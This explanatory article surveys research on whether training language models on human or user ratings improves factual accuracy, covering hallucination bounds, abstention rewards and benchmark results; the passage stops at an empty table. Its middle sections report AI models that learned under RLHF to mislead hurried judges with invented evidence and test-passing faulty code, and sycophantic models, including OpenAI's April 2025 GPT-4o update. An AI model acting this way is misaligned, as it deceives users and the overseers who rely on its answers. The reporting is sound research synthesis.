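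To isolate the effect of one rating, developers would have to train the model twice, with and without the rating, and keep everything else identical. For the largest InstructGPT model, the final stage of training alone took as much computing as a machine doing 60 million billion operations a second would do in a day. Two runs can also differ for random reasons, such as the order of the examples, and this difference would probably be larger than the rating's effect.

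Each rating slightly changes how the model answers many questions. If one rating had no effect, 200,000 of them would have none either.

### What a thumbs-down leaves out

A thumbs-down also contains little information. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying a birthday among 365 equally likely dates takes about 8.5 bits, but learning only that it isn't 15 June provides about 0.004 bits. A ranking of nine answers provides more, up to 18 bits, but only about the order of those answers, so it can't supply the right date if none of them contains it.

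A thumbs-down doesn't show where the mistake is. In fine-tuning, a written answer provides a target for every token, whereas a rating usually applies to the whole answer. If a 500-word biography contains one false date, a thumbs-down lowers the score of all 500 words, including the true statements. A reward model can only learn what was wrong from many rated answers, and it may instead learn to penalize something else that the low-rated answers share, such as their length.

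A single thumbs-up or thumbs-down is also hard to use in a method built on comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula needs two answers to the same question, but a user has normally seen only one. Developers can pair the rejected answer with another that they generate or take from someone else's conversation, but they still have to establish that the other answer is better. Alternatively, they can train a model on individual answers marked right or wrong.

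A written correction such as "his birthday is in autumn, not June" identifies the faulty passage and narrows down the right date. Developers can also turn it into a new answer to train on. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a model used people's comments to write several revisions of an answer, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the revision that best incorporated the comments. But an error in the comment can pass into the training data.

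## Does training on ratings make a model's answers more accurate?

Training on ratings sometimes makes a model's answers more accurate, depending mainly on what the ratings reward. In several experiments, training on ratings that marked answers as true or false greatly reduced the share of false answers, especially when admitting ignorance scored better than a mistake. Training on general preferences has had mixed effects, and some models stated more falsehoods afterwards.

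### OpenAI's early results

OpenAI reported in 2022 that InstructGPT answered more accurately than GPT-3. OpenAI's contractors examined answers to tasks such as summarising a passage, in which the model should use only the information the user supplied. GPT-3 made up information in 41% of these answers and InstructGPT in 21%. InstructGPT also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions.

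Training on ratings may not have caused the drop in made-up information. When OpenAI announced the models, it reported that versions fine-tuned on written answers but not yet trained on ratings made up information in about 8% of answers across all model sizes, compared with 17% for InstructGPT. Fine-tuning on written answers had apparently reduced the problem, and training on ratings then brought some of it back. On TruthfulQA, fine-tuning on written answers made little difference, but training on ratings raised the score from 21% to 41%.

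OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a different drawback. RLHF hardly changed GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exam questions (73.7% before, 74.0% after). But it worsened the model's calibration, which is how closely the probability a model assigns to an answer matches how often such answers are right. On part of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the average gap between probability and accuracy was 0.7 percentage points before RLHF and 7.4 afterwards. A wider gap makes a model's probabilities less useful for deciding when it should abstain.

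### When the preferred answer is false

Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary preference data more directly in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*. They started with a public collection of about 80,000 pairs of answers, in which people or AI judges had chosen the better answer in each pair. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, mark every answer as factual or hallucinated. After adding some deliberately falsified answers and balancing the mix, they had 45,000 pairs, which they used to train seven open models with DPO.

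Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven models. Qwen2-7B's rate rose from 18.2% to 23.8%. The rate fell only in the two models that had hallucinated most before the training.

The researchers blamed pairs in which the preferred answer was false and the rejected one true. For example, if the question was what the capital of Australia is, a rater might prefer a fluent sentence about Sydney to the single word "Canberra". To test this, they reversed the preference in all such pairs and ran DPO again. The hallucination rate was lower than after the first run in all five models for which they report the comparison, and in Qwen2-7B it fell to 17.6%, slightly below its starting rate. This is fairly direct evidence that the false preferences had raised the hallucination rate.

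Their full method, F-DPO, also trains the model harder on pairs in which one answer is true and the other false. It cut the rate to 8.2% for Qwen2-7B and from 42.4% to 8.4% for Qwen3-8B, a newer model. But the rate for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, rose from 9.8% to 11.6%, despite the claim in the paper's abstract of a consistent improvement over the original models.

Ordinary DPO may do less harm in practice. Chaduvula and colleagues added false answers and balanced the combinations of true and false, so their data may contain more pairs in which the preferred answer is false than ordinary ratings do.

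### A separate reward for "I don't know"

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried a reward that teaches a model when to abstain, which reversing bad preferences doesn't do. A right answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, as in the earlier calculation for Kalai's birthday. They compared this with a two-valued reward, which gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else.

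The two-valued reward treats an abstention the same as a mistake, so a model never gets a lower reward for guessing than for abstaining. The three-valued reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a mistake. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected reward for answering is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is higher than the reward for abstaining only if p is above 50%.

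The training algorithm has the model write several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose the model writes two answers, a wrong date and "I don't know". Under the two-valued reward both get −1, so neither is better than average and the model learns nothing from the pair. Under the three-valued reward "I don't know" gets 0 and the average is −0.5, so training makes the abstention more likely and the wrong date less likely. If most answers in a group are right, the average is above 0 and training discourages abstention. The model can therefore learn to abstain mainly on questions it usually gets wrong.

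The researchers trained on CRAG, a collection of factual questions with reference answers, and tested on CRAG and three similar collections. The table gives the averages for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with abstentions calculated as the remainder.

| | False answers | Right answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From memory** | | | |
| Before training | 53.1% | 32.1% | 14.8% |
| RLHF | 57.8% | 20.7% | 21.5% |
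| Two-valued reward | 63.3% | 36.7% | 0.0% |
| Three-valued reward | 20.5% | 31.0% | 48.5% |
| **With retrieved documents** | | | |
| Before training | 54.1% | 37.7% | 8.2% |
| RLHF | 49.6% | 42.9% | 7.5% |
| Two-valued reward | 47.7% | 52.2% | 0.1% |
| Three-valued reward | 18.8% | 44.4% | 36.8% |

The two-valued reward produced the most right answers and nearly eliminated abstention, but it also produced the most false answers when the model answered from memory. The three-valued reward cut false answers by more than half, both from memory and with documents to consult. The model also gave more right answers than before when it had documents, but slightly fewer from memory, where nearly all the improvement came from saying "I don't know" instead of something false.

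The RLHF figures are weak evidence about human ratings because the paper doesn't explain how the researchers trained the reward model. The gain was also smaller for a stronger model, Llama 3.3 70B, whose false answers fell from 28.6% to 21.0%.

The reward for abstaining needs to be chosen with some care. On CRAG with documents, Wei and colleagues compared rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5. False answers rose from 19.4% with a reward of 0 to 26.9% with −0.5. A reward of +0.5 reduced them to 15.8% but increased abstentions from 24.0% to 33.7%. A reward of 0 scored best on the researchers' own measure, the share of right answers minus the share of false ones.

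Other ways of teaching a model to abstain can fail badly outside the subject it was trained on. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the model to say "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong in all 256 attempts. The fine-tuned model abstained on 91.3% of school-level maths problems, although the original had solved 83% of them. The model trained with the three-valued reward solved 84.6%.

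### Who decides what is true

In both experiments, machines supplied most of the judgements of truth used in training. Wei and colleagues had a language model compare each answer with a reference answer and told it to assume that the reference was correct. This is much easier than checking a fact from scratch, but it still requires a good judge. When they used a simple rule-based check instead, the trained model answered 3.6% of CRAG's questions incorrectly and almost none correctly, and abstained on the rest. The rules probably rejected correct answers in unexpected wordings, so the model was rarely rewarded for attempting an answer.

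In the final evaluation, three different judges put the hallucination rate between 18.2% and 20.2%, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one judge's quirks.

The evidence from Chaduvula and colleagues is weaker, because GPT-4o-mini both labelled their training data and judged the trained models. If it wrongly labelled 15 June as Kalai's birthday in the training data, it would also mark that date as correct when the trained model repeated it. The researchers compared its judgements with people's on a sample of answers and found a correlation of 0.8. They also tested Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, whose correct answers are fixed in advance. The original model scored 50.0%, ordinary DPO lowered this to 47.2%, and F-DPO raised it to 58.5%. F-DPO therefore improved accuracy on this test too, but the change was proportionally much smaller than the fall in the same model's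 hallucination rate, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, from 7.2% to 0.8%.

These studies are good evidence that training on truth labels works if the labels are mostly right. They don't show that human raters would supply equally good labels, or do so at a price developers would pay.

### Reasoning models and final answers

Developers often train reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, using reinforcement learning with an automatic check of the final answer. This suits mathematics, where a program can compare the result with a known solution. The reward there is accurate, but it covers only the final answer, not the working.

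Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared reasoning models with similar models without this training. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did worse than DeepSeek-V3, the same company's ordinary model, on all three of their hallucination tests. R1 answered 45.2% of TruthfulQA questions truthfully, compared with 53.0% for V3. On a test of judging which of two answers is correct, R1 scored 51.8% and V3 scored 70.6%.

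This doesn't always happen with reinforcement learning. In the same comparison, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 beat the company's ordinary model, GPT-4o, on all three tests. Several of the worst results came from small models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's written reasoning, without reinforcement learning. One of these answered only 6.9% of TruthfulQA questions truthfully. All these comparisons are between finished models that differ in several ways, so they can't isolate the effect of the reward.

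The researchers looked at 200 questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not, and traced most of R1's errors to false steps in its reasoning. A reward for the final answer alone doesn't penalise such steps if the answer is still right. It also gives no guidance when every attempt fails, because all the attempts get the same reward. If a model has a 1% chance of finding the right answer on each attempt, there is a 92% chance that eight attempts will all fail.

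Li and Ng therefore added a reward for each sentence of the working. Another program checked the sentences against passages from Wikipedia. A sentence earned +1 if the passages supported it, −1 if they contradicted it, and 0 otherwise. Qwen2.5-7B's share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, and the model also became much better at maths.

Reinforcement learning can also make models answer questions they should decline. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, gave models maths problems that lacked the information needed to solve them. Standard reinforcement learning could reduce the models' refusal rate by more than 80%. Making unanswerable problems 10% of the training data restored much of the tendency to refuse, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

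### How false answers earn good ratings

Most of what people ask a chatbot has no reference answer. If developers rely on people's judgement instead, a false answer can get a good rating because it is persuasive.

Wen and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models with RLHF on questions about long passages and on programming tasks, then asked people to judge the answers within three to ten minutes. The models became better at convincing these judges but no better at the tasks. The judges' rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24% for the passages and 18% for the programs. Although nobody had trained the models to deceive, some learned to support wrong answers with invented or selective evidence, and others wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests a hurried person would try. The judges' time limit was close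 to the conditions that Google's raters described.

Confident wording also helps an answer seem accurate. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had models write more and less assertive answers. Assertiveness distorted how many factual errors raters perceived. An invented date stated without hedging may therefore look more accurate than a correct date stated tentatively.

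Training on ratings can also make a model's answers less accurate by encouraging sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) analysed about 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's preference data to find which features of an answer predicted the rater's choice. Agreement with the user's stated views was among the strongest predictors. Raters also favoured truthful answers, so the data rewarded both agreement and truth. These conflict only when the user is wrong, for example about the date of someone's birthday, because agreeing then means giving a false answer.

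The researchers used common misconceptions to test such conflicts. The reward model for Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic chatbot, preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a bare truthful one 95% of the time. It preferred the sycophantic reply much less often when the truthful one also explained the mistake. However, the researchers don't attribute sycophancy entirely to ratings. The language model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, and optimising for the reward model's scores increased some kinds of sycophancy while reducing others.

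In a 2025 study of advice about personal conflicts, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality and trusted the chatbot more. The study was about advice rather than facts, but a company that trains on users' satisfaction would reward the same tendency.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to withdraw a ChatGPT update that made the model more sycophantic, as it explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its chatbots on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and also changed its use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal,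 which had been holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the old and new versions to different groups of users, the small group that tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favourable figures and released the update.

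The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating that the company had just added to training. If users reward agreement, a more agreeable model will do well in both training and the test. The test could show that users liked the update, but it was a poor way to find out whether they liked it because it agreed with them.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. This reduced much of the harm without retraining. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

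It is unclear how much of the damage in this case came from the thumbs ratings, since OpenAI released several changes together and called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI also didn't publish figures on factual accuracy before and after the update. The behaviour it described is mostly bad advice and flattery rather than false statements. Still, a model that validates users more readily will probably confirm more of their mistakes. OpenAI also acknowledged using its hallucination tests more to track progress than to block releases, and promised to treat hallucination as a possible reason to hold back a launch.

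### Four biases in users' reactions

Meta ran into similar problems with the AI characters that users can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained 15 successive versions of the characters' underlying model, aiming to make conversations more engaging rather than more accurate. Among other things, the team trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a "love" reaction, write a comment, or continue the conversation within ten minutes.

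The team found four biases in these signals:

- Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question and waited for the final answer. A model trained on their reactions therefore favoured long answers over asking what the user meant.
- Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and compliments are common, which rewarded flattery.
- The balance of positive and negative reactions varied between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for images. A model could predict reactions fairly well by recognising the kind of conversation, without assessing the answer.
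- The predictions depended too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation, rather than on the quality of the latest reply.

All four could affect a rating of a factual answer. If a user asks about "Adam Kalai" without saying which one, the model may need to ask, but a model trained on thumbs-up ratings would tend to give a date.

Meta's team concluded that these signals were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. It uses only predictions of whether a user will give a thumbs-up and whether they will continue the conversation, and only as additional scores for ranking candidate answers before fine-tuning. The main reward comes from the preferences of trained annotators. Ranking is safer because it can only select from answers that the models have already written, whereas reinforcement learning keeps moving the model towards whatever scores highly.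 But ranking doesn't remove the biases, because the model still trains on the selected answers.

The failed release of Version 12 had shown that a misleading reward can lower engagement. Version 12 beat the previous version in 70.7% of comparisons according to a reward model trained on users' conversations, but in only 43.7% according to one trained on internal conversations. When Meta tested it on real users, one of the two main measures of engagement hardly changed and the other fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

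Engagement training also seems to have reduced accuracy. Version 7 scored 79.5% on MMLU and 50.5% on a difficult maths test, while Meta's general-purpose Llama model of the same size scored 83.6% and 68.0%. The two models' training differed in many other ways, so the ratings may not explain the whole gap. But when raters choose the more engaging reply, training on their choices does little to reward accuracy.

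### Would better raters solve the problem?

Collecting more ratings of each answer may do little to improve a reward model. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same pairs. They trained some reward models only on unanimous judgements and others on the judgement of one annotator chosen at random. Tested on unanimous judgements, one type of reward model scored 70.9% after training on unanimous judgements and 71.0% after training on randomly chosen ones, compared with 66.8% without either kind of training. Random disagreements seem to cancel out across many examples. The researchers caution that they tested engagement, and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

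Errors that raters share don't cancel out. If most people prefer a confident wrong date to "I don't know", more ratings will only teach the reward model that preference more precisely.

Experts make fewer of these errors in their own fields. Rein and colleagues (2023) measured the difference with GPQA, a set of deliberately difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with full access to the web and an average of more than half an hour per question. Guessing would have yielded 25%. A contractor with 15 minutes and no knowledge of astrophysics is therefore very unlikely to judge an answer to a hard astrophysics question correctly. But the experts still got about a third of the questions wrong, and a company would need different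 experts for each subject its users ask about.

AI assistance can help raters find mistakes. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise computer code. People who used it wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people using it did so less often than the model alone. This is encouraging for code, where a rater can run the program to check whether a bug is real.

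A rater checking a fact may have no such test. Si and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true, giving some of them explanations from ChatGPT and others passages from a search. The two groups were about equally accurate, and the people with ChatGPT's explanations worked faster, but they tended to believe the explanations even when these were wrong. Showing people arguments on both sides reduced this problem but didn't make them more accurate than those who read the search passages.

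Assistance therefore seems most useful when it leads the rater to a source. It is riskier when it gives only a verdict, particularly if the assistant resembles the model under review and is likely to make the same factual errors.

Better raters also can't help much when both answers in a comparison are false.

### Which ratings help

The most useful ratings for accuracy come from people who have checked whether a specific claim is true, using a source or a reliable test. The scale should rank "I don't know" below a right answer and above a wrong one, because otherwise it encourages guessing. The training data should also mix questions the model can't answer with enough questions it can, so that it learns to tell them apart.

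General preferences are a much less reliable guide to accuracy. Training on them can improve accuracy when raters recognise the truth and care about it, as may have happened with InstructGPT on common misconceptions. It can also reward falsehoods when raters are hurried, are working outside their field or want the model to agree with them. Developers who train on preferences therefore need to measure factual accuracy separately, without relying on more preferences from the same people.

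An ordinary user's thumbs-down can still help, because it usually means something went wrong. It would probably improve accuracy more if it prompted someone to check the answer than if developers trained on the rating unchecked. Checking takes time, so developers will have far fewer verified ratings than unverified ones. Some false answers would remain even if every rating were correct.

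## Why do false answers remain after training?

False answers remain partly because no training text contains every fact people ask about, and partly because developers' tests reward guessing. Ratings can discourage guessing, but they are a poor way to supply the missing facts.

### Facts that appear only once

In pretraining, the stage before any fine-tuning, a model learns to predict the text in a huge collection. Spelling follows patterns, so the model can learn to spell even words that rarely appear in that text. But no pattern connects Adam Kalai's name or career to the day he was born, so a model can only guess the date unless its training text contained it.

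Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, estimated that a pretrained model's rate of false statements about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, should be roughly at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the model should give false dates at least 20% of the time.

Facts the model has seen only once matter because they provide an estimate of how much it hasn't seen. Suppose the text contains 1,000 birthday notices in random order, and 200 of them are about people no other notice mentions. The next notice is as likely as any of the others to be about someone mentioned nowhere else, so the chance that it names someone new is about 20%. This method goes back to Alan Turing.

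A model that predicts text well should therefore assign a probability of about one fifth to a birthday notice naming somebody new, and about a fifth of the birthday notices it writes will name such a person. It has no information about these people's birthdays, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so nearly all the dates it writes for them will be false.

The result doesn't explain every false answer. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, because these appear very often in the training text. Titles of books and articles usually appear several times too, yet chatbots have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database. Models can also fail at tasks that follow a rule. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts, probably because it reads text in tokens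 rather than letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

### The exact bound

Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They proved that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the number of questions that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by N. W is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is.

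If s is 20% and there are 100 million training examples, the second term subtracts about 0.5 percentage points and the third about 1.5. A perfectly calibrated model would then answer at least 18% of the questions falsely. With a million examples, the third term grows to 11.8 points and the minimum falls to about 8%. With 10,000 examples, the third term exceeds 90 points and the bound gives no information.

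The proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. It uses a test that classifies a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain small probability. The test is applied to a collection of statements, half of them true and half chosen at random from the false ones. A well-calibrated model writes false statements at least about twice as often as the test misclassifies statements. The test misclassifies a false statement if its probability is above the cut-off, and the model is fairly likely to write such a statement. It also misclassifies true statements below the cut-off. If these true statements make up a fifth of real text, a calibrated model also has to give a fifth of its probability to statements below the cut-off, and nearly all statements below the cut-off are false.

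The bound applies when the training text has no errors and users ask each question as often as it comes up in the text. Each question must also have one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the other answers, with only one way to write it. Real text contains errors and many ways of stating a fact, which would probably raise the error rate, while any pattern in the answers would lower it. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate stays close to s under these conditions, so the bound could not be much higher.

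### Why the bound doesn't make false answers inevitable

A model can avoid the lower bound on errors by abstaining when it is unsure. The 2023 version of the bound did not account for abstention. The later version does, but it subtracts δ, which is large for a model that abstains much more often than abstentions appear in its training text.

Suppose the text gives a date for every birthday question, and a model gives the correct date for 80% of the questions and replies "I don't know" to the rest. The model assigns a high probability to all of its own answers but to only 80% of the answers in the text, because the text also has dates for the questions to which the model replies "I don't know". The difference, δ, is 20 percentage points. If s is also 20%, the two cancel and the bound falls to zero, which is right because this model never gives a false date.

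Pretraining alone is unlikely to produce such a model. It rewards accurate prediction, which tends to make δ small, and people rarely start a sentence about a fact and then admit they don't know it. Later training has to teach the model to abstain where a writer would have answered. This should worsen its calibration, as RLHF did for GPT-4, although that result came from multiple-choice questions and a somewhat different kind of calibration.

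Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. No model can answer every question correctly, because it has no way to find some answers, such as unlisted birthdays.

Giving up calibration doesn't prevent false answers if the model still always answers. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) use "innovation" to mean giving some probability to statements outside the training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions, a model that does this will almost certainly produce some false statements, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data doesn't change this as long as the model keeps innovating. For example, a model that gives birthdays for 1,000 people who don't appear in its training text will get about three right by luck.

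This result also concerns arbitrary facts. It assumes all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so it doesn't apply to a new sum that the model can work out. A model can also say "I don't know" without innovating, since its training data can contain that reply.

### Why guessing pays

Developers could train a model to abstain, but they often choose between versions by their scores on standard tests, and most of these tests discourage abstention. They give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a false answer or "I don't know". If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score is p for answering and 0 for abstaining, so guessing raises its expected score whenever p is above zero. On 1,000 questions about strangers' birthdays, a model that always guessed would give about 997 false answers and still outscore one that always abstained.

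Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests used in prominent rankings of models and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" would probably get a 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, whereas a "fair" answer containing factual errors could get a 5 or 6.

The remedy they propose is to make a false answer cost more than an abstention. Suppose a model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer scores 1, an abstention 0, and a false answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

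p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is above t. For a threshold of 0.75, a false answer costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 preprint prints 2 here, but its own formula gives 3, as does the version published in *Nature*.) A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 60%, it expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and should abstain. A threshold of 0.5 makes the cost 1, the value that worked well in TruthRL, and a threshold of 0.9 makes it 9.

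Kalai and colleagues also recommend stating the scoring rule in the question, so that the model can adjust to it. They tried this with GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. Without a stated rule, the model was right on 16.0% of questions, wrong on 20.8%, and abstained on the rest. When told that abstaining would earn nothing, it was right on 21.8% and wrong on 76.7%. Its accuracy rose by about 6 points and its false answers nearly quadrupled, with no change to its parameters.

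Telling models the penalty for errors didn't make them cautious enough. When the stated penalty for an error was 3 or 9, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all had negative scores, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

### What raters would need to know

The same calculation applies to rating scales. On a scale from 1 to 7, like the one OpenAI's contractors use in Project Lily, suppose a right answer gets 7 and a false one gets 1. If the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure, "I don't know" has to score 1 + 0.75 × 6 = 5.5. A rater who finds the reply unhelpful might give it a 2. Answering would then have a higher expected rating whenever the model was more than about 17% sure.

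This assumes that raters notice every false answer. If they miss half of them and give those a 7, false answers will average 4. Even if abstentions score 5.5, the model would then score higher on average by answering whenever its confidence is above 50%. Instructions to raters should therefore specify a score for abstentions, and raters need enough time to check the answers.

Telling raters to rank a right answer above "I don't know", and "I don't know" above a false answer, isn't enough to set the confidence threshold above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. In a reward model based on the Bradley-Terry formula, that threshold depends on how consistently raters follow each part of the ranking. If they preferred the right answer to the abstention 73% of the time, and the abstention to the false answer 95% of the time, the threshold would be about 75%.

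The best confidence threshold for answering also depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up acronym matters less than a false statement of how many people a lift can carry. A company could tell its raters to score abstentions higher on medical questions than on trivia, but someone would have to decide how much higher, and users rarely say how sure they want a chatbot to be before it answers.

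### Why ratings are a poor way to teach new facts

Developers could instead try to teach the model the facts it lacks. Gekhman and colleagues showed in 2024 that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can damage a model's existing knowledge. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reproduced the effect and looked for its cause.

Researchers sorted questions into those a model always answered correctly and those it never did. They then fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, on 8,000 questions of each kind, and tested it on other facts it had known beforehand. Its accuracy on these facts reached 93% while it was learning the format of the task, but fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. Accuracy didn't fall when they trained the model only on facts it already knew, so the new facts caused the drop, rather than fine-tuning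 in general.

Learning new facts seems to make a model forget old ones mainly because facts about similar things interfere with each other. To test two other explanations, that the new facts used up the model's capacity or that the training taught it to answer even when it hadn't learned the answer, the researchers taught it invented facts. After learning that a made-up city called Bergadena was in Greece, along with other facts of this kind, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the invented places had random codes for names, such as "Loc_fcfb42", it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. By analogy, teaching a model Kalai's birthday might make it less accurate about other researchers.

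Kaplan and colleagues greatly reduced the damage with self-distillation, which penalises changes from the model's own earlier predictions. Accuracy on the old facts then fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new ones. Training only the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, also protected the old facts, but the model learned only 1% of the new ones. This method therefore suits developers who want to change how a model answers without adding facts.

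These experiments used written answers and models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they don't show directly what ratings would do. But raters who compare answers can't teach a model a fact that none of the answers contains.

Training a model on correct answers doesn't eliminate false ones. In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train three models on pairs of answers. The preferred answer was true, and the rejected one was a falsehood to which the model assigned a high probability. The correct answers came from a collection of facts, not from human raters. The table shows the share of right answers on two sets of questions, many about obscure subjects.

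| | PopQA, before | PopQA, after DPO | Wikidata, before | Wikidata, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.1% | 9.7% | 20.7% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3% | 13.1% | 24.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.7% | 15.7% | 27.6% | 54.4% |

Accuracy rose considerably on the Wikidata questions but fell on PopQA for all three models. Liu and colleagues argue that when the right answer starts out very unlikely, DPO mostly makes the false answer less likely instead of making the right one more likely.

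Many false answers have been traced to common facts that crowd out rare ones. If the training text mentions brand A's red shoes a thousand times as often as brand B's blue shoes, a model may learn to associate shoes with red and ignore the brand. The right answer can still be among the model's likelier candidates, as it was for Qwen3-4B on 31.6% of PopQA questions. The model answered only 13.1% correctly, so ratings could in principle have promoted some of the right answers it missed. After DPO, the right answer was among the candidates for only 18.1% of questions.

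Liu and colleagues got much better results by combining DPO with ordinary next-word training on the true statements, which raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on PopQA to 37.7%. They recommend doing this during pretraining because they found that models were harder to teach after later training. Most of this benefit probably came from showing the model the true statements rather than from DPO's comparisons.

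### How often recent models give false answers

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models on SimpleQA's 4,326 short factual questions, such as the years in which the Mexican politician Santa Anna was vice president. They also tried a simple safeguard in which the model answered each question twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The shares of false answers and abstentions in the table were calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by about a percentage point.

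| | Right | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| with the safeguard | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| with the safeguard | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| with the safeguard | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |
| with the safeguard | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The safeguard reduced false answers in every model, by as much as two-thirds in three of them. It also reduced correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

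These figures measure how well the models answered obscure questions with short answers, and they probably overstate the error rate in everyday use. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI, and one of the company's models graded the answers. The researchers caution that they didn't set up the test as a controlled comparison between models. All four developers have since released newer models.

In a study published in May 2026, Forum AI, a startup that evaluates chatbots, tested longer answers about current affairs by putting more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, at least one factual error appeared in nearly 36% of all answers about elections and in nearly 52% of Grok's, the highest rate of the four. A long answer with one mistake counts the same in these percentages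 as an answer that is entirely wrong. The study also reported that 90% of election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but that figure includes answers with no factual error.

Forum AI graded the answers with an AI model it had built with advice from experts in foreign affairs and geopolitics. The error rates therefore depend on how well that model detected mistakes. Anthropic said it would welcome a chance to review the underlying data, and the other three developers didn't comment.

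Forum AI also found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried errors.

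## How is a single wrong answer corrected?

To correct a single answer, somebody has to notice that it is wrong and, for most methods, find out the right answer. They can then change the text the model has written, change what the model reads before it writes, or change its parameters. The table compares eight methods for a chatbot that gives 15 June as Adam Kalai's birthday. The operator is the company that runs the chatbot, either the model's developer or another business that uses the model in its own product.

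| Method | Who is protected | How fast it acts | What else it may suppress | Does the false association stay in the parameters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
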